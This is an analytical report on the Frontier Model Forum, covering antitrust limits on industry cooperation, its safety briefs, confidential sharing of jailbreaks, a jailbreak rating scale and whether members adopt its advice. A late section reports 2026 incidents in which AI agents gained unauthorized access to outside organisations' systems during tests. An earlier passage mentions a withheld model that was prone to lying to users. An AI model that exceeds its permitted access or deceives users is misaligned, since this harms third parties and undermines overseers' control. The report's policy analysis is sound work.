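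If Google tells OpenAI about a new way to trick a model into giving weapons advice, each company can fix its own model and still decide when to release it. But if they agree that neither will release a stronger model before June, customers lose the benefit of competition between them until then. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to delay releases as a restriction of output, which can be illegal whatever the motive. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

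Government officials have already accepted cooperation of the first kind in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing information about AI weaknesses and incidents, but doubts that it resolves questions about release dates or the pace of development. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

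The Forum's present work is mostly on the safer side of this line. Its board may help keep it there, because policy staff are less likely than heads of research to discuss training budgets or release dates with their counterparts. Appointing technical leaders to the board would give the Forum more knowledge and authority, but the Forum would also need stricter rules on what they could say to one another. Its admission criteria also carry a legal risk. If members kept an important safety test to themselves and a customer or regulator then required it, a rival outside the Forum could complain that the members had shut it out of the market.

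Uncertainty may still discourage useful cooperation. According to AI Central, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. Ferguson has criticised the withdrawal, so his opposition to an exemption does not mean he opposes clearer guidance. Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, also rejected an exemption, and many favoured guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described to it.

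Guidance, however, binds neither courts nor private parties, so a customer can sue over an agreement that the Justice Department has decided to leave alone. Hetzscholdt (2026) describes such a suit in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, a newsletter post that he credits to ChatGPT. The suit, filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleges a pact to slow development. The post concludes that the public evidence so far does not prove an unlawful cartel, but the suit helps explain why companies might want Congress to act. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

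## What the Forum's workstreams produce

The Forum publishes most of its joint work as short documents. By 10 September 2026 it had issued 18 briefs, five longer technical reports and a research update on nuclear security. It published one brief in 2023, on red teaming, then seven in 2024, four in 2025 and six in 2026. Four of the technical reports came out between April and August 2025, and the fifth in February 2026.

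The Forum's annual report lists four workstreams, and the menu on the Forum's *Updates* page shows that it has added a fifth, on nuclear risks. The table below sorts the documents by subject, though a few could fit under more than one.

| Subject | Briefs | Technical reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 | 0 | Biosafety thresholds; what to disclose from safety tests |
| Cyber risk | 1 | 1 | AI for cyber defence; managing advanced cyber risks |
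| Security of AI systems | 3 | 0 | Security of AI agents; copying of models |
| Frontier AI frameworks | 4 | 4 | Components of a framework; third-party assessments |
| Nuclear risk | 0 | 0 | One research update |
| General or mixed | 5 | 0 | Red teaming; incident reporting |

The Forum published nine of the briefs and three of the technical reports in fiscal 2025. Its program spending that year, roughly $1.8 million, also paid for expert meetings and the system members use to share information. The 12 publications therefore cost less than about $150,000 each on average, or about a third of an average second-round grant from the Fund.

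The founders planned a public library of tests. The Forum's list of publications does not include one, although two of the briefs classify such tests.

### Description, recommendation and requirement

An industry body can describe what companies already do, recommend what they should do, or set requirements that an outsider can check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) mostly describes current practice. It covers the main techniques that developers were using or building at the time to test for dangerous capabilities. A company new to the subject can learn from it how others run these tests, but it sets no requirements for the company to meet.

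In a typical recommendation, the Forum's brief on biosafety thresholds says developers should judge a model's biological risk from several evaluations rather than one. This is sensible, but a company could follow it by running two weak tests.

A testable requirement might oblige a developer to run three named tests before each release, including a trial with at least 100 novices, and to publish the results within 30 days. Anyone could then check whether the developer had complied. The briefs on biosafety thresholds and on incident reporting contain no rule of this kind, and the Forum has no mandate to impose one on its members. As the Forum notes in the biosafety brief, nobody yet knows which combination of evidence shows that a model has become dangerous. This is a good reason for caution, because a precise rule written too early might commit every company to the wrong tests.

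Some of the Forum's advice is nearly precise enough to check. In June, Meserole told a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026) that an AI agent is more likely to leak private data if it can read that data, take in material from untrusted sources and communicate with the outside world. He said one precaution for riskier uses is to give no single agent all three abilities. An engineer could check this against a list of the agent's permissions. To make it a requirement, the Forum would mainly have to say which uses count as risky. Meserole also pointed out that an agent with fewer permissions can do less for its user.

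Formal standards are another way to turn such advice into requirements. Meserole cited a project at INCITS, an American standards body for information technology, on managing the risks specific to frontier AI. If the project produces a standard, auditors could check any company against it, including those outside the Forum.

### The biosafety threshold

A frontier AI framework depends on thresholds, the points at which a developer has to test a model further or add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares four ways to set them: by the model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, a numerical estimate of the risk, or whether the model would help someone carry out a particular attack. Developers mostly use capability thresholds for biology. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk and indicate danger better than computing power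 does.

The six members' frameworks share one central threshold, with small variations. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources open to them. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus, which it reached after discussions with experts from universities, industry and government.

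The consensus omits two things an evaluator would need, a definition of "significantly" and a baseline, meaning the resources a novice would have without the model. Some members substitute "meaningfully" or "materially" for "significantly". The Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about the word's meaning, which makes their results harder to compare. According to the members' thresholds as of May 2025, reproduced in an appendix to the brief, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools.

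The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 15 percent with the online resources of 2023, and 24 percent with what is freely available today. With a new model, 26 percent succeed. The model adds 16 percentage points over OpenAI's 2021 baseline, 11 over Anthropic's 2023 baseline and 2 over Amazon's current one. OpenAI might conclude from these results that the model had crossed the threshold, while Amazon concluded from the same results that it had not.

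Each approach has a drawback. If the baseline rises every year, successive models can each add a little to what novices can do without ever crossing the threshold, even as novices become much more dangerous. A fixed baseline prevents this but eventually becomes outdated, and a developer may then restrict a model that adds nothing to what people can already get. The Forum set out both arguments without choosing between them. Five weeks later, its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) still called the baseline an open question that might benefit from more uniform practice across the industry.

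The brief does not bind the companies, since each keeps its own wording and decides whether a model has crossed its threshold. Crossing a threshold mainly calls for further assessment or more safeguards, because a novice with a model's advice still needs a laboratory and materials. The brief is most useful as a reference. It lets outsiders compare six thresholds that were previously in six separate documents, and it matches types of test to types of question. For example, to find out whether a model can help novices solve practical problems, it recommends uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not.

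Another biology brief, from March 2025, covers what companies should disclose after such tests. The Forum describes three tiers: information for the public, information for trusted experts only, and information that should stay private. This gives companies a reasonable way to be open without helping an attacker, but they still decide which results belong in which tier.

### Cyber risks, outside assessors and incidents

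The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) starts from the steps common to its members' frameworks, which follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The Forum notes that every member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds and safeguards for these threats are hard to set. The report adds no promises on cyber risk to those in each member's own framework, which the member can rewrite.

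The August 2025 report on third-party assessments, part of a series about putting frameworks into practice, also cannot require a member to accept an outside assessor. The Forum's admission criteria come closer to a requirement, because applicants have to show that they support outside evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting...* (May 2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a developer discovers that an intruder has copied part of a model. Warning other developers so that they can check their own systems is information sharing. Cutting off the intruder and repairing the damage is incident response. Notifying a regulator because a law requires it is incident reporting.

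Much of the brief's advice is for whoever writes the reporting rules. The Forum wants them to define a reportable incident precisely, leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels, and make sure that telling peers about something in confidence does not by itself legally require a company to report it. The brief does not propose its own definition or a deadline in hours or days.

The advice is partly sound. A vague rule could bury a regulator in trivial reports, and companies would share less if anything they said in confidence might become a legal filing. But the Forum's members would have to file these reports themselves, so they benefit from narrow definitions and generous deadlines. The Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports when companies are expected to know the cause already. A regulator could avoid this by asking for a brief notice within a day or two and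 a full analysis later, which would still give the public an early warning.

### What members tell one another

The members also share information that they do not publish. All six signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, after the Forum had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections with their experts and lawyers. Before that, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing, and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. A jailbreak is a repeatable way to get a model to do something that its safeguards should prevent. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

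- flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks and corrupted training data
- threats to a model, such as who is trying to break into it and how
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or the ability to act without human control

Only members can receive this information, and they may use it only for the nine safety or security purposes set out in the Forum's May 2026 brief. For example, a company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may use it to train its own model to resist them, but not to make the model better at writing software.

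The voluntary agreement allows members to share but does not appear to oblige them to. Suppose each of the six knows of one serious flaw that also affects the others' models. If all share, each learns of five more. A company that keeps quiet while the others share also learns of five, without admitting its own, so members can free ride even though outsiders cannot use the channel. The small membership helps, because the other five would soon notice a company that never contributed and might stop sharing with it.

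The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had used the channel to exchange security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate work or an attack. It planned to invite other frontier AI companies to join a trial. Three months later, the Forum said the exchange had led to specific safety improvements at member companies, but it did not name any.

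Meserole told Congress in June that all members were party to the agreement, but he gave no figures for its use. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on whether agencies might have to disclose information that companies volunteer. His requests suggest that legal uncertainty still limits the exchange, 15 months after the members signed.

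The Forum could publish figures on sharing without revealing any of the flaws. If it reported that five members had shared 40 items in a year and that 12 of these had led another company to change a safeguard, outsiders would have good evidence that the channel works. If it also reported that one company had supplied 36 of the 40, they would know that the channel depended heavily on that company.

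### The copying of models

The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026, says the three companies were sharing information through the Forum's channel to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which often costs much less than building a comparable model from scratch. It is adversarial when a developer does this to a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms of use. The story relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

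OpenAI and Google had both raised the subject publicly two months earlier, on 12 February 2026. On 23 February, Anthropic published an account of how it detected such copying, and the Forum published a brief on the subject. The timing suggests coordination, but the companies might have been reacting to the same events.

This work has a real safety rationale. Meserole explained to the subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, and that if the developer of the copy releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. The companies also have a great deal of money at stake. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit.

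The best-documented case of sharing is therefore one in which sharing served both safety and profit. It shows that rivals can exchange sensitive information through the Forum, but not that they will do so when it embarrasses them or costs them sales. The jailbreak collections are better evidence that they will, because a company that shares a jailbreak admits that its own safeguards failed.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

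In autumn 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats, the most specific of the products described here. Jailbreaks vary greatly in how much they help an attacker. Without a common scale, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, or a company may spend time on a harmless one before addressing a dangerous one. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score each jailbreak on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

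Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the result to CVSS, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Each category has a score from 0 to 3. The last column of the table rates an invented jailbreak that gives an attacker a considerable advantage over existing tools but works only on a narrow group of targets. The jailbreak is fairly easy to use and hard to find.

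| Category | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards | 2 |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can use it with little effort | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment to find | Anyone can look it up | 1 |

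The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The invented jailbreak gets 3 for severity and 3 for likelihood, for a total of 6 out of 12. The total helps determine a final tier, from low to critical, so this case would probably fall in the middle.

Capability gain also limits how high or low the final rating can go. A jailbreak that offered nothing new but was versatile, simple and widely known would score 0, 3, 3 and 3. Without the limit, its total of 9 would put it above the invented case, although an attacker would gain nothing from it. Under the Forum's rule, a company would handle such a jailbreak through its normal policies.

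A jailbreak's score for capability gain depends on when it is rated, because assessors compare it with the tools available at the time. This helps a company decide what to fix this week, but it is less suitable for tracking danger over several years, for the reason the Forum gave in its biosafety brief. A jailbreak that scored 3 in 2026 might score 0 in 2028 only because freely available models had caught up, even though it could still do as much damage.

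Anthropic proposed such a scale before the Forum did. It published a draft with four very similar categories in early July 2026, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The scores in Anthropic's version produce a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. Tom's Hardware noticed the resemblance but could not confirm that one scale grew out of the other. If the Forum's scale did grow out of Anthropic's, the Forum's contribution was to turn one company's draft into something its competitors could accept. That would still be valuable, because a scale used by only one company is of little help in comparing companies.

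The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. Because the scale has so few steps, small disagreements can change the total considerably. If a second assessor scored the invented jailbreak one point lower in every category, and a third scored it one point higher, their totals would be 2 and 10. But assessors could agree and all be wrong, for example if the scale gave too little weight to a jailbreak that was difficult to find but devastating. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the scale before then.

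AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* had earlier objected that developers graded reported jailbreaks by criteria outsiders could not see, and often gave outsiders no way to report one. Publishing the scale's categories helps with the first problem but does not create a way to report jailbreaks. The Forum's announcement includes supportive statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. None of the five companies promises in its statement to use the scale.

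### What SEMATECH delivered

SEMATECH mostly produced equipment tests, specifications and cost models that a chip plant could use directly. For example, any member could enter its own figures into SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model to decide which machine to buy. Suppose machine A costs $2 million and machine B costs $3 million, and each costs another $2 million to run over five years and processes 500,000 wafers in that time. If 70 percent of the wafers from A are good, each good wafer costs $11.43. If 95 percent of those from B are good, each costs $10.53, so the more expensive machine is the better purchase.

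The jailbreak scale is the Forum's nearest equivalent, because it also gives competitors a common way to measure something they used to measure separately. But assessors may honestly disagree about how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, whereas purchasing managers with the same records would calculate the same cost. The cost method also led directly to a decision, while the Forum's announcement gives no timeline for fixing jailbreaks in each tier.

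The contrast is sharper for specifications. Silicon Valley Group's engineers could start on the first subsystem in SEMATECH's ranked list. The biosafety threshold is more like asking a supplier for a machine that is "significantly" more reliable than competing machines. The buyers would have to agree on a number and on which competing machines they meant before an engineer could design it.

The Forum's evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts may be its closest equivalent to SEMATECH's equipment tests, because a safety team can test a model on them, change a safeguard and test it again. Keeping the datasets confidential is not in itself a fault, since a public collection of dangerous prompts could help an attacker, and SEMATECH also reserved its early results for members. The Forum said in February 2026 that it hoped to share more about these resources later in the year. Even a short account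 of how many prompts the datasets contain and how experts checked them would help outsiders judge their quality.

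## Whether members adopt what the Forum recommends

All six members have published frontier AI frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum says in its annual report that it "played a key role in pioneering" them. The dates only partly support that claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Forum published its first brief on the subject. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs after the brief, but by then they had also promised governments they would.

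### A test of adoption

A member has adopted one of the Forum's recommendations if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the member's own document contain the practice?
2. Did the practice appear there after the Forum recommended it?
3. Is there evidence, ideally from outside the company, that the member follows it?

Suppose the Forum recommends in March that developers let outsiders check their virology tests. Company A had promised this a year earlier, so the recommendation did not cause its promise. Company B adds the promise in June but never lets anyone in, so it has changed only its written policy. Company C also adds the promise in June, and in September a university laboratory publishes the results of its check. Only C made the promise after the recommendation and then kept it, and even C may have acted because a new law required it.

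The table applies the test to three practices. Most of its information on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers examined evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index does not cover Amazon or Microsoft. The last row gives the date of the Forum's first paper devoted to each subject.

| Member | First framework | Capability thresholds | Outside assessment | Disclosure of test results |
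|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes, in most detail | Promises outside review of its compliance and risk reports | Yes, the most open of the four graded |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Varied outside testing, some of it paid for by OpenAI | Yes |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes | Paid outside testing, no formal audit | Yes, in less detail |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes for biology, but reviewers called its thresholds undisclosed | Some outside tests, no audit of its framework | Yes, but no tests for manipulation |
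| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Outside experts tested Nova Premier | Yes for Nova Premier |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | No independent grade | No independent grade |
| *The Forum's paper* | November 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 | March 2025, on biology |

Among the Forum's recommendations, capability thresholds show the clearest adoption. All six members have them, and three adopted them after the Forum began publishing on frameworks. But the thresholds are rarely numerical, so an outsider can confirm that a company has one, but not whether the company applied it correctly.

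Some members began outside assessment and disclosure before the Forum existed, so it can't have introduced these practices to them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, four months before the Forum was founded, described tests by outside experts and included some of the results. The Forum's later papers may have improved how members carry out both practices.

### Credit for the later frameworks

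Google published its framework in May 2024, ten months after joining the Forum. The Forum had not yet published anything about such frameworks, but its members may have discussed drafts in private. Anthropic's first framework is harder to credit to the Forum, because the Forum was then two months old and had no executive director.

The Forum could have made more difference to Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the three late starters. Its brief on the components of a framework appeared on 8 November 2024, about three months before they published their frameworks. By then the Forum could draw on the experience of three other members and pass it on, much as SEMATECH spread its method for calculating equipment costs. Doing so would be a contribution even though the Forum had not invented what it passed on.

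Neither the Forum nor its members have published the drafts that would show whether members adopted what the Forum recommended. The Forum would deserve much of the credit for Amazon's biological threshold if Amazon's October 2024 draft had no such threshold and the published version used a Forum working group's wording, but little if the draft already had the threshold.

### Other reasons to write a framework

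In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, all six companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The commitments also cover all three practices in the table. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, explain what part outsiders play in assessing those risks, and tell the public how they were carrying out their promises.

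The Paris deadline explains the timing of the last three frameworks better than the Forum's brief does. The Forum also held an event at the Paris summit on aligning companies' frameworks with one another. It was therefore helping members meet a government deadline, so its effect is hard to separate from the deadline's.

Developers outside the Forum provide a rough comparison. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had frameworks by late 2025, so at least half of them adopted one without belonging to the Forum. Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai both promised in Seoul to publish a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found that neither had done so by June 2026. All six Forum members kept that promise, which is modest evidence that the Forum helped. It may equally reflect the Forum's admission rules, which favour companies that already take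 safety seriously.

Since then, laws have made the Forum's contribution still harder to isolate:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they set thresholds and use outside assessors. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect in January 2027. It cannot have caused the original frameworks, but companies may already be revising them to prepare for it.
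- **The EU's code of practice**, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks for a safety framework, outside evaluation in many cases, and reports to the EU's AI Office.

These rules apply to different models because EU law sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in training, while California and New York set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup> (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations would therefore count in Europe but not in either state. The largest models of all six members probably exceed the European threshold, so the members would face most of these duties even if the Forum closed.

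Meta provides a partial check on the EU code's influence, because it refused to sign while the other five members signed. Its framework also received the lowest grade of the four members in the Future of Life Institute's index, which is consistent with the code influencing companies more than the Forum does. But Meta started later than the other three, and a company less interested in outside assessment is also less likely to sign a code that calls for it.

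The White House and several leading developers have released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. If a member strengthens its framework in 2027, an evaluator will have to consider whether this commitment, two state laws or the EU code caused the change before crediting the Forum.

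### What the Future of Life Institute's grades show

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collected public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. It uses the US scale, where an A is worth 4, a C is 2, and an F is 0.

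| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI (not a member) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The four members average 2.07 overall, and the five non-members average 0.64. This gap overstates the Forum's effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the field in safety work before they founded it, and the Forum admits only companies with a safety record. Members' scores also differ widely. Meta's score is closer to that of Z.ai, the highest-scoring non-member, than to Google's. If the Forum had brought its members to a common standard, their scores should be closer together.

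The evidence on uplift studies, which the Forum's biosafety brief recommended in May 2025, is more direct. Thirteen months later, the institute found that none of the nine companies had run such trials on the flagship models it examined. Some developers have run them on other models, and the Forum is helping to pay for a large trial. Trials with human volunteers also take much longer than automated tests, so a company may not finish one before releasing its next model. Even so, members were not following this specific recommendation for their most important products.

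Outside assessment was also limited. Reviewers found that almost no company had an independent expert check its safety evaluations. Google and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. The tests may still be accurate, but testers who want another contract have a reason to please the company. OpenAI said that outside testing of one model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Testing that late can still protect customers, but it cannot prevent accidents involving the company's staff and systems during that earlier use.

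The index's reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, so another panel might give different grades to the same evidence. The reviewers also relied largely on what companies chose to disclose. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could have sound safety practices and still do poorly on both of these indicators. The specific findings, such as the absence of uplift trials, are therefore more useful here than the overall grades.

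### Openness about tests

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. They asked each company to report on its own practices, and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not, including Anthropic. They then let the companies respond before finalizing the scores.

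The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM, which is not in the Forum, scored 95. The five Forum members in the index (all except Microsoft) were in a middle group that averaged 36. Since 2024, Amazon's score has fallen by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29. Part of the fall may be because the researchers substantially revised the questions for 2025.

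These scores are a poor overall measure of adoption because much of the index covers training data, energy use and other subjects that the Forum rarely addresses. Its findings on safety tests are more relevant. Companies generally reported running tests, but often said little about their methods and gave outsiders too little detail to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators assess a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it saw in training.

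Wan and colleagues suggest that the Forum's members scored in the middle because large companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one. This would produce similar scores without any common policy. The companies' disclosures support this explanation. Amazon's closely resembled Google's, and Anthropic's resembled OpenAI's, but no one pattern was common to all five, as there might have been if they were all following the same advice.

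Microsoft appears in neither index, so outsiders have no comparable grade for its framework or its disclosures.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies can also weaken a practice after adopting it. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

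A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped for six months while its rivals continued, customers would move to the rivals' models, and the public might be no safer. Anthropic would also lose income that pays for its safety research. But a pledge that depends on competitors has little force when every competitor makes the same exception, because each company can cite the others as a reason not to stop.

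The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described roughly the same thing. They found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar commitments, and one reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks across the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe, according to the institute. His claim goes further than the revised documents, which allow such a release but don't show that any company plans one.

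The Forum did not visibly respond to the change. Its list of publications contains nothing about it, and Anthropic remained a member. The new policy also did not clearly break the admission rules, because a company can give its safety reviews the power to suspend a deployment without promising when it will use that power.

The episode also weakens the case for crediting the Forum when members' frameworks are similar. Four members loosened the same kind of promise, and no title on the Forum's publications list suggests that it advised them to. Competitive pressure can evidently make members' frameworks similar without the Forum's advice.

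California's SB 53 may have added to the pressure. It requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a firm promise to pause became a legal risk in January 2026, less than two months before Anthropic's change. There is no direct evidence that this influenced Anthropic, but weaker promises are a foreseeable side effect of such laws, since a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

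A member's conduct can also be better than its written framework. According to Fladgate, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards in internal tests. The model was prone to lying to users, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold it. The decision is still stronger evidence of a working safety review than a sentence in a framework, but nothing connects it to the Forum.

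Anthropic's treatment of a new model that month is harder to judge. It did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although it and most other leading developers had given the institute such access for about two years. But CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving the institute early access, and lifted the block only on 11 October, so Anthropic may have had less choice than its announcement suggested.

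### When models reached outside systems

In 2026 several members disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests or training. What the companies did can be compared with what the Forum had advised on security and incident reporting.

| Incident | Developer | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: first of three organisations breached | Anthropic | July | Anthropic |
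| May: agents used an outside website | OpenAI | Early September | Unclear; OpenAI confirmed it |
| June: Australian government health statistics portal | OpenAI | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| July: the AI company Hugging Face | OpenAI | 16 July | Hugging Face |

OpenAI and Hugging Face jointly attributed the July intrusion to OpenAI's models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the May incident for months before it became public. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had targeted another website before Hugging Face, apparently in the May incident.

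Part of the delay came from slow detection. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice what its models had begun doing in cybersecurity tests that spring. A company cannot report an incident before finding it, so the date of discovery matters as much as the date of the incident, but companies have not consistently published both.

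In early August Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed further cases, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI had targeted real people and organisations during the institute's tests. OpenAI announced another incident at the same time, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. By the end of September Google and Meta had also confirmed that they had failed to contain their models, which brought the total to four of the Forum's six members. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had exceeded acceptable limits. Many were presumably minor, but the few made public are clearly a small part of the total.

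### What the Forum had advised

The Forum's brief on security practices for AI agents came out on 3 June 2026, after the incidents in April and May, so those incidents cannot show that members ignored it. The Hugging Face intrusion came about six weeks after the brief. OpenAI might have acted on the advice by then, but that is little time for a large company to change how it runs its tests. The Forum had also published a general paper on security in July 2024, which mainly described how companies were protecting their models at the time.

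The Forum's May 2026 brief on incidents is a better test. In it, the Forum advised governments to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. California's law already worked much this way. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act largely leaves out internal research models and tests run before a product reaches the market.

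Members therefore had to rely on voluntary channels, as the Forum had intended. The Forum's sharing agreement covers models' ability to act without human control, and an agent that leaves its test and enters another organisation's system seems to fit that description. If OpenAI recognised the May incident early and told the other members, they could have checked their own records before the summer.

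The sequence of events suggests that Anthropic either received no such warning or did not act on it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that the July revelations about OpenAI's models prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own. It then found breaches going back to April. An effective warning in May or June would probably have started that search sooner. This inference depends on the still uncertain date when OpenAI understood what had happened, and it does not show whether members shared other incidents successfully.

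The Frontier Model Forum had no visible part in the response to the July and August incidents, and by 10 September it listed no publication about them. Its brief of 31 July concerned AI agents and biological tools. The jailbreak scale it released in the autumn addresses a different problem from a model exceeding its limits during a test.

On 4 August more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a confidential system for reporting incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes the Linux Foundation, a supporter of the plan, as saying that no broadly adopted framework for this existed. The Forum's agreement was then 16 months old, but it covers only six companies, so the statement may be fair even if those six use it well.

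### What confidential sharing would leave behind

The Forum's best defence is that useful sharing has to be confidential, since publicity could help attackers and discourage companies from admitting failures. Members may therefore have privately warned one another about every incident in the table. The public record would look much the same whether or not they used the channel, so the Forum's silence alone does not show that it failed.

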